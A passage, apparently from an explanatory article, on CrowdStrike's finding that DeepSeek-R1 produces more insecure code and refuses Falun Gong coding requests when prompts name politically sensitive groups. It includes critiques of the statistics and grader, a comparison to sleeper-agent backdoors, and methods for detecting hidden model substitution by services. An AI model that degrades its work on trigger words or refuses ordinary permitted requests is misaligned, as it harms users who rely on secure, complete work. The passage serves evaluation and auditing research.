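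Without such additions, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the prompt stated that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. CrowdStrike also reports significantly worse code after mentions of the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. A test that recorded only refusals would not detect these differences.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad result, because CrowdStrike gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, a gap of at least 8.2 points between two given versions would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Among 120 comparisons, the expected number of gaps that large would be three or four even if the wording had no effect. The Tibet prompt also changed both the type of system and its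 location. An industrial control system in the United States, which was among the options, would be a fairer comparison, but CrowdStrike doesn't report that rate.

Another AI model assessed the code. It identified vulnerable programs with 91% accuracy in a sample of 85 that a person had also scored. That sample is too small to show whether the model was equally accurate for every topic, and if it could see the word "Uyghur" in a program, the word might also affect its assessments.

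The refusals are harder to explain away. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the whole program in its written reasoning, sometimes after noting that the group was sensitive, and then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the model without external filters, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

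CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have given certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers planted the conditions in sleeper agents, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how this one arose. The model could be using a separate procedure for sensitive topics, or its usual procedure could be working less well because of an unusual word. Since the weights are public, researchers could compare the circuits for matched prompts about Tibet and the United States.

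### Telling the causes apart

When a model runs only on a company's servers, the timing of a change gives some clues to its cause. If the answers change for every user on the same date and stay changed, an update is the most likely cause. If identical prompts sent on the same day produce two distinct groups of answers, misrouting is more likely. A change that always follows a particular word seems to come from the model itself, but Miao and colleagues note that routing can also depend on the prompt. For example, if a service sent political questions to a cheaper model, users would see the same pattern as if a single model handled those questions badly.

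Their test can't determine whether a difference comes from another model, a hidden instruction or an added tool. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat a gap in accuracy as evidence that a service differs from the official one, and suspect substitution only when the answers also match a specific other model. Even then, they don't infer that the seller meant to deceive, and they point out that a service that passes could switch models later.

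Anthropic states that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. Its own records could confirm this, but outside tests could not, because a deliberate reduction and an accidental fault can produce the same answers.
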